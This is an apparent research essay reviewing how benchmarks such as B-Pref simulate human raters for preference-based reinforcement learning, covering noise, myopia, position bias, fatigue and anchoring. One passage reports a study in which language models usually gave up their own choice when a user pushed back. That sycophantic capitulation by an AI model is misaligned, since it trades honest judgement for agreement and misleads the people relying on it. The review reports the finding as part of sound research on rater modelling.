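| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Mistakes alone could produce nearly as many disagreements as MultiPref contains. If four Mistake teachers each reverse 10% of their answers, at least one will dissent on 34% of queries, however clear those queries are, compared with 39% in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences instead of their mistakes, and they may be right, but the number of splits doesn't establish it.

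The conclusion therefore depends on causes that the researchers themselves assigned. When raters disagree about a long reply and a short one, length is a plausible reason, but one rater may have read carelessly. Checking whether the same people favour short replies across many pairs would help, because random errors wouldn't produce that pattern.

There is also evidence that some disagreements over text are close calls. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two replies before choosing, and found that those who went back and forth between the replies at least twice disagreed with other raters more often.

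When doctors judge whether chatbot replies meet medical criteria, vague wording doesn't seem to explain much of their disagreement. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), which criterion was applied explained about 16% of the variation in whether a reply passed, but only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. If a few badly worded criteria caused most of the disagreement, the second figure should be higher. The remaining disagreement could still reflect different standards, hard cases and error.

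Values are harder to isolate. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to judge pairs of replies by 21 principles, such as being helpful and avoiding cruelty. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different replies, so a rater had to decide which mattered more.

Even when the principles didn't conflict, the human answer went against them in 29% of cases in one dataset and 14% in the other. Those answers could reflect carelessness, a different reading of the principles, or mistakes by GPT-4o. Buyl and colleagues also analyse each dataset as if one person had labelled it, so their results don't show whether different raters had different priorities.

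### One hundred teachers with one reward function

Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, built a team of 100 scripted teachers for walking, running and robot-arm tasks. Each teacher is a copy of B-Pref's program with its own settings:

- β is 1, 5 or infinity.
- γ is a random number between 0.8 and 1.
- The mistake probability ε is a random number between 0 and 0.2.
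- The tie threshold is a random number between 0 and 0.2 reward points.

All 100 teachers use the ground-truth reward, and none of them skips queries. Each query goes to one teacher at random. The average ε is 0.1 and the average γ is 0.9, the same values B-Pref uses. Ties must be very rare on Walker, where a 50-step segment can earn about 50 points. When the agent earns an average of 600 points per episode, B-Pref's Equal teacher has a threshold of 3 points.

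PEBBLE performed much worse with the team than with the oracle. On Walker, its score fell from about 1,000 to roughly half that, and on Quadruped it failed to learn a usable way of walking.

Xue and colleagues try to stop the reward model from reacting too strongly to inconsistent answers. Their network turns each state and action into a bell curve over a set of hidden variables, and turns a sample from that curve into a reward. A penalty pulls all the curves towards the same standard one, which keeps the estimated rewards within a narrow range. The method then combines the rewards from several such models, giving more weight to a model when its curve stays further from the standard, which the researchers interpret as confidence.

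This almost restored the oracle's results on Walker, Button Press and Hammer. It came close on Quadruped and on Cheetah, a running task, and helped less on Sweep Into. The penalty had to be unusually strong. On Cheetah, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 10 to 100 increased the score from about 200 to 400 to nearly 600.

Xue and colleagues also varied the size of the team on Cheetah. With one imperfect teacher, both the new method and PEBBLE fell short of the oracle. The new method clearly outperformed PEBBLE with ten teachers, and by a larger margin with 100. They conclude that the new method suits diverse preferences.

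Another possible explanation is that it suits noisy answers. The learner isn't told which teacher answered, so a large team is practically the same as one script with new settings for every query. The single teacher kept the same settings throughout, so the comparison may depend on which settings it got.

### Where would the team disagree?

Suppose the team is split evenly among the three values of β, and ignore myopia for now. On a close query, clip A earns 30.5 points and clip B earns 30, while on a clear one, A earns 40 and B earns 20.

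Now replace the scripts with 100 raters. In the clear query, A shows a fast robot that stumbles and B a slow, steady one. Sixty raters care most about speed and 40 about steadiness, and each makes random slips 10% of the time. The table shows the expected number who pick A on the first showing, and how many would pick A more often than B if they judged the pair many times:

| Group and query | Pick A the first time | Usually pick A |
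|---|---|---|
| Scripts, close query | 78 | 100 |
| Scripts, clear query | 90 | 100 |
| Raters, clear query | 58 | 60 |

The scripts disagree more on the close query, but they all have the same underlying preference. If each script answered the query enough times, all 100 would favor A overall. The raters would stay split 60 to 40 however many times they answered, even though the difference between the clips they compare is obvious.

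Myopia is the only one of Xue and colleagues' settings that gives the team a real difference in standards, which is how much the end of a clip counts. In the earlier example, a robot walks well for 40 steps and then stumbles for 10 in the first clip, and stumbles for 40 and then walks well for 10 in the second. Teachers with γ below about 0.94 usually prefer the second clip, and the others usually prefer the first. With γ spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the team splits about 68 to 32, and repeats won't change that. The team has no similar difference over speed against steadiness, or over whether running counts as walking.

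### Why a less rational teacher can be more informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) also gives every teacher the same reward function, but its learner knows each teacher's β and chooses which teacher to ask. Barnett and colleagues found that the most rational teacher is often the wrong choice.

For example, suppose the learner already knows that A is better than B, and thinks the gap is equally likely to be 1 point or 4. An oracle would pick A in both cases, so the learner would gain no information from its answer. A teacher with β = 1 picks B 27% of the time if the gap is 1 and only 2% of the time if the gap is 4. The probability of the smaller gap rises from 50% to 94% if this teacher picks B, and falls to 43% if it picks A. The learner can therefore learn about the size of the gap from either answer, which matters when an agent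 has to weigh one bad step against many good ones.

The oracle is more useful when the learner doesn't yet know which option is better, so a good strategy starts with rational teachers and moves to less rational ones. Barnett and colleagues tested this in a simulation where 21 teachers, with β between 0 and 4, compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. Over 100 queries, choosing the teacher by expected information worked better than always asking the most rational one, always asking one with β = 1, or picking at random.

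All of this depends on knowing β and on the teachers sharing a reward function. A learner that assumes β = 1 when the teacher's β is 5 will estimate every gap at five times its true size. In the example with 100 raters, 58% of first answers favour the fast robot. A learner that treats the other 42% as noise would estimate that the fast clip is better by about 0.3 points, although hardly any of the raters see the two as close. Barnett and colleagues leave teachers with different reward functions to future work.

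### Scripts that want different things

Some later simulators include teachers with different reward functions. A toy problem in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) has four groups of simulated raters, each with its own reward function. A standard reward model blends the four functions into one. The proposed method instead infers a hidden variable that represents whose preferences it is modeling, and recovers all four.

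*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* does something similar with simulated walking and running robots. Each simulated user approves or rejects a small set of clips, and different users see different clips. The software assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's answers, retrains the groups' models, and repeats. Each user's answers also slightly influence the other groups' models, so that a small group's model isn't trained on only a handful of answers. The software then trains one agent for each group.

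These agents served the simulated users better than either a single shared agent or a separate agent for each user when answers were few and noisy. The paper uses three measures of overall benefit to users because a single normalized return doesn't make sense when users have different reward functions.

These simulators can produce firm disagreement on clear queries, but researchers have to decide what each group prefers and how large it is. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on text, including the 2024 method, simulated disagreement with features and frequencies that the researchers had chosen. A method that can separate four clearly distinct groups might do worse with real raters, whose standards could vary gradually or change from one task to the next.

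A result with real clip raters suggests that the problem may matter in practice. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested ways of choosing informative queries, mainly with an oracle. On the crowd answers that Yuan and colleagues had collected, none of the methods predicted well, and choosing queries carefully was no better than choosing them at random. The researchers suspect that the crowd contained groups with different preferences.

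Ordinary errors could also explain this, as could raters who don't judge clips by total reward. If the crowd data record who gave each answer, researchers could fit one reward model to all raters and separate models to groups of raters, then compare how well they predict held-out answers. If the grouped models predict better, that would be evidence of lasting differences between raters, and the fitted groups could supply reward functions for a more realistic team of scripts.

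## Which measured biases are missing from the simulators, and does it matter?

B-Pref's scripted teachers leave out position bias, carry-over between queries, anchoring and fatigue, and no other simulator for preference-based reinforcement learning seems to cover them properly. How much this matters depends on the bias. Showing the clips on random sides removes nearly all the harm from position bias. But if raters reliably want something other than the ground-truth reward, collecting more answers won't help. No published experiment seems to have tested whether adding any of these four biases changes which learning method performs best.

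### What SimTeacher cannot express

SimTeacher, the program behind all six B-Pref teachers, works only from the rewards in the two segments, the agent's average return and its own five settings. The version that Lee and colleagues print therefore can't reproduce several things that people do:

- **Position bias.** Swapping two segments swaps their probabilities. Except in exact ties, if the teacher picks clip A 70% of the time when A comes first, it also picks A 70% of the time when A comes second.
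- **Carry-over.** The program keeps no record of earlier queries and makes each random draw independently, so a run of falls can't make the next clip look better.
- **Anchoring.** A number on the screen or an earlier guess has no way to enter the calculation.
- **Fatigue.** β, γ and ε stay the same throughout training. The skip and tie thresholds do change, but they follow the agent's performance and ignore how long the teacher has been working.
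- **Thinking ahead.** The program ignores what the agent could earn after a segment ends, so it can't judge by regret.

Li and colleagues built scripts whose errors depend on what the clips look like, but these don't fill the first gap because they also assume that order makes no difference.

A teacher with the wrong goal would be easier to add. An experimenter could generate the teacher's answers from one reward function and score the agent with another. B-Pref uses the same function for both.

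### Simulators in neighbouring fields

Fatigue simulators do exist for other kinds of labelling. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) study systems that classify some images themselves and pass others to an expert. In one experiment, the simulated expert's accuracy follows curves from real people labelling small photographs. These curves are a better starting point than a guess, but they aren't typical. Among 2,571 people, Mou and colleagues found only nine who passed the attention checks and still lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session. In a group that large, luck alone could produce some drops of that size.

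*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates annotators over two working days. They tire further as they pass set numbers of annotations, and their moods vary from one period to the next. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) is closer to the subject because its three synthetic annotators score an agent's situation. One of them gives erratic scores to traps that look rewarding, which the paper justifies partly by fatigue. However, the paper doesn't describe the scores becoming more erratic over time, so this annotator is just noisy.

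The nearest example for anchoring uses text. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) took multiple-choice questions that tend to trigger known biases, including anchoring, turned each into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The anchor is part of the question. In the paper's illustration, a doctor sees asthma in a patient's record and overlooks signs of heart failure. This differs from a rater being influenced by the previous query or by a score on the screen.

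Two other simulators include consistent errors but don't tie them to a particular human bias. In *ABC-Align* (2026), the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and the biased teacher's weights are shifted in a random direction by an adjustable amount μ. By my calculation, the teacher disagrees with the true reward on about 7% of pairs at μ = 1 and about 25% at μ = 4.5. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) simulates people who compare texts for media bias. The simulated annotator always overrates or underrates up to 200 randomly chosen texts by a fixed amount, in addition to making ordinary errors on close pairs.

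Researchers also use language models in place of human raters. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) adjusted a pool of these models to vary about as much as people do, and the pool's choices showed some of the same biases. People preferred the longer reply 62% of the time, and the models did 64% of the time. People preferred replies with lists 69% of the time, and the models did 63% of the time.

Language models have their own biases, though. Wang and colleagues contrast the 5-point gap between first and second replies in their human data with position biases of 25% to 75% that others had found in GPT-4 and Claude in 2023. Those models are old, and the measures may not be equivalent, but a language model's position bias can clearly differ in size from that of humans. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 15 models to justify a choice they hadn't made, and nine almost always noticed that it wasn't theirs.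 In a separate test, when the user pushed back against a choice the model had made, the typical model gave it up 91% of the time. A benchmark that used such models as teachers would partly measure how well a learner copes with those models' particular weaknesses.

The table compares what researchers have measured in people with what simulators include:

| Bias | Evidence from people | Simulators |
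|---|---|---|
| More errors on close or similar pairs | Indirect for clips, stronger for moral choices | Stoc, Mu and colleagues, Li and colleagues |
| Judging by where the agent ends up | Good, but from one simple driving game | Not in B-Pref, though the regret formula can generate answers |
| Lasting differences in standards or values | Thin for clips, stronger for text | Groups of scripts with different reward functions |
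| Overlooking small details | Interviews with 12 people who compared robot clips | None that models attention, though a script could leave the detail out of its reward |
| Position on the screen | Good for web pages, mixed for text, none for clips | None for clips, apart from accidental bias in language models |
| Carry-over | One experiment with a virtual dog, conflicting results for text | None found |
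| Anchoring | Strong for judging documents, none for clips | Horter and colleagues, with anchors inside text questions |
| Fatigue | Mixed for text, indirect for clips | Mou and colleagues and *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, but not for preference queries |

The interviews in the fourth row come from Lyu and colleagues, who found that people can miss less noticeable features of a robot's movement and then settle on criteria based on what they happened to see.

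Most of the biases that have no simulator have not been measured well using clips. The main exception is judging by where the agent ends up. Of all the biases in the table, it has the best evidence from people watching an agent, but B-Pref's teachers do not reproduce it.

### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Random mistakes are costly, but they don't change which answer is more common. Suppose a share p of careful answers to a query would favour clip A, and raters reverse each answer with probability ε. The observed share is then

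q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If the teacher flips each label with probability ε = 0.1, a 60% preference becomes 58%. Flipping multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the majority preference stays the same as long as ε is below 0.5.

The number of answers needed to detect a small majority grows with the inverse square of its distance from 50%. At ε = 0.1, that means 1/0.8², or about 1.6 times as many answers as with no mistakes. At ε = 0.3, it means about 6.3 times as many, four times the number needed at 0.1. Cheng and colleagues only doubled the number of queries when they raised the error rate from 10% to 30%, so it isn't surprising that PEBBLE did much worse. (A neural network doesn't simply count votes, so the comparison is rough.)

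Some methods for handling wrong answers assume that the share of wrong answers shrinks as data accumulates. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat wrong answers as occasional outliers. They prove that their method recovers the reward if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of answers. B-Pref's Mistake teacher doesn't meet that condition, because its mistakes grow in proportion to its answers. The method made learning more robust in their experiments on robot control and text, but the proof doesn't explain success at a constant error rate.

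Position bias can reverse a majority. Suppose 43% of people prefer clip A, and being on the left adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing a clip. If A is always on the left, the log-odds rise from −0.28 to 0.22 and A gets 55% of the votes. Collecting more answers only makes the wrong result look more certain. If A is always on the right, it gets 31%. Showing A on each side half the time brings the average back to 43%.

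Even when the sides are randomized, position bias adds a little noise. For close queries, a bonus of 0.5 requires about 13% more answers, compared with 56% more for the Mistake teacher's errors. Leaving position bias out of a benchmark therefore matters little, provided that the software used with real raters randomizes the sides. If it always put the agent's newest behaviour on the right, a bias towards the right would teach the reward model that the newest behaviour is better.

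Fatigue shifts errors toward the end of a session. For close queries, the information in an answer is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², which falls from 0.81 to 0.09 if the error rate ε climbs steadily from 0.05 to 0.35 during the session. The last answers then carry a ninth as much information as the first, and they concern the most highly trained agent, when the differences left to judge may be subtle. The first quarter of the session supplies about 44% of the information and the last quarter only 9%.

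A script with a constant ε of 0.2 would have the same average error rate and almost the same total information, but would spread that information evenly. It would therefore hide the difference between a method that makes most of its queries early and one that makes most of them later. But the climb to 0.35 is invented, and nobody has measured anything like it in clip raters.

Drift in a rater's standards is easier to deal with than a rise in careless errors. *Pref-GUIDE* converts people's running scores into preferences, treating two scores as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. It compares only moments within the same five-second window, on the assumption that standards barely change in that time. A rater who gets stricter over an hour therefore does little harm, but the learner gets no direct comparisons between early and late behaviour.

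Anchoring could be worse than either if the interface displays the reward model's prediction. Suppose 40% of people prefer clip A, the model wrongly predicts A, and one person in five accepts the prediction. A then gets 52% of the choices (0.8 × 40% + 20%), and the labels appear to confirm the model's mistake. This could become a feedback loop, but designers can avoid it by not showing predictions.

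Inconsistent raters can also change the majority verdict. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a dataset about harmful requests, the verdict changed on 18.6% of the prompts, although the remaining raters weren't necessarily more accurate.

Which labels are wrong matters too. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a dataset of chatbot replies before training reward models on it. Reversing the labels on the closest pairs changed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, nearly as many as reversing half of all labels at random (44%). Reversing those on the clearest pairs changed only 23%. This exaggerates the effect of human confusion, since a rater who guessed on the close pairs would get about half of them right. Still, Li and colleagues also found, using clips, that errors on similar pairs usually did more damage than errors spread uniformly.

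Checking the reward model's accuracy may not reveal the damage. In the same experiments, reversing 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Asking raters to review their answers may not help much either. Wu had 50 people choose between two replies and then justify their choice, but sometimes showed them the reply they had rejected. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time. A scripted benchmark at least reveals the harm caused by its own faults, because it scores the finished agent with the ground-truth reward.

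### When the learner misunderstands the rater

A learner can do badly even with perfectly consistent answers if it misinterprets them. The main studies of this problem use demonstrations, in which a person shows the agent what to do, so they apply to preference queries only by analogy.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, then tried to infer their reward functions. When the learner treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, the demonstrations could leave it with worse beliefs than it started with. For example, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a small reward nearby because the large one is too far ahead to notice. The learner concludes that the small reward is nearly as valuable as the large one, and more demonstrations of this kind would strengthen the mistake.

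A learner that knows about a teacher's bias can learn more because of it. In a driving task with four possible reward functions, a simulated driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them. The learner's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 it would get by guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only when the reward function gave enough weight to speed. This behavior gave the learner more information about the reward, and its loss fell to 0.690.

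Chan and colleagues also found that the learner often did better when it assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed plain noise. This is encouraging for modeling raters, because the type of bias is probably easier to establish than its exact strength.

B-Pref hardly tests this kind of misunderstanding, because Myopic is its only teacher that consistently values the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues don't tell the learner which irrationality the teacher has, and they acknowledge that this could lead to poor inference.

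*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the rater can produce a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible value. The proof relies on the rater's behaviour differing from the model at exactly the actions that ended up in the data, and real raters are unlikely to differ from it in this way.

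The good answer requires an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the evidence points towards a single best reward function and gets steadily weaker on either side of it. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour, and halving it halves the bound. The constant c measures how sharply the evidence peaks.

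The bound can be too loose to be useful, though. For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues also limit D by a formula based on the discount factors. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.99, that limit is 360, so the bound guarantees practically nothing. A neural-network reward model also may not satisfy the assumption.

Their experiments are more reassuring. In small grids and a lunar landing game, modest errors in the assumed model of human behaviour led to modest errors in the inferred reward. They also collected landings from 10 people, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the inferred reward steadily improved. The "real" behaviour came from a program trained to imitate all 10 people together, so the test provides little evidence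 about differences between individuals.

### Should benchmarks simulate more faults?

The best reason to keep simulators simple is that failures are easier to diagnose. If a method works with Myopic but fails with Mistake, its developer knows to work on reversed answers. If the teacher had six faults at once, the same failure would be hard to explain. Testing every combination also takes many more runs as biases are added. Five settings at three strengths each make 243 teachers, and adding position bias, carry-over and fatigue would make 6,561. Each teacher needs several runs for every method and task.

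Extra faults can also make a benchmark look more realistic than it is. In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) proposes a method in which people mark the moments that influenced their choice. He tested it with B-Pref's five faults and concluded that it helps even when feedback "follows a more realistic pattern". But Lee and colleagues never checked those patterns against people, and the marks came from software that analysed a trained agent. Karalus argues that ten scripted runs per condition are more useful to researchers than a study with a few participants. The runs do give a more precise estimate of how the method performs with scripted feedback, but adding runs doesn't make that feedback more like a person's.

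If a simulator leaves out a human fault, experiments with it can't show how that fault affects learning. In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) recommend including as many human characteristics as possible. They list seven for people who advise an agent, including changing goals, cognitive bias and slow responses, but their demonstration covers only accuracy and availability. An experimenter can also reset simulated users, while people carry what they have learned into the next experiment.

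*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bases its "realistic" adviser on an earlier trial with people, in which advice was right 48% of the time and available 27% of the time. It also includes a perfect adviser and one that is half as accurate and half as available as the realistic one. The trial figures come from one simple task and may not apply elsewhere, but their source is clear to readers. Preference-based benchmarks could also set ε from human data, starting with the 12% flip rate implied by Lyu and colleagues' repeated robot clips.

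Some omissions may not matter. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trained agents on people's ratings of individual behaviours and on simulated ratings. Unlike the simulator, people often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar returns, but the agents' performance differed only slightly. This result covers only one method, which uses ratings instead of comparisons. There are few other results to compare it with, because researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms from 2012 to 2024 on anyone but themselves, according to a review cited in the same paper. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already called for studies of which features distinguish human feedback from a simulated oracle's.

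I think benchmarks should add faults one at a time, starting with those that have some evidence from studies of people watching agents and that collecting more answers wouldn't correct. Judging by regret best meets both criteria, although computing regret for a walking robot requires a good estimate of what the robot could still achieve. Fatigue is much easier to program, since ε only has to rise with the number of queries. Before making fatigue a standard setting, researchers could test several learning methods with a rising ε and with a constant ε that has the same average. If the methods rank the same both times, the benchmark doesn't need to include fatigue.
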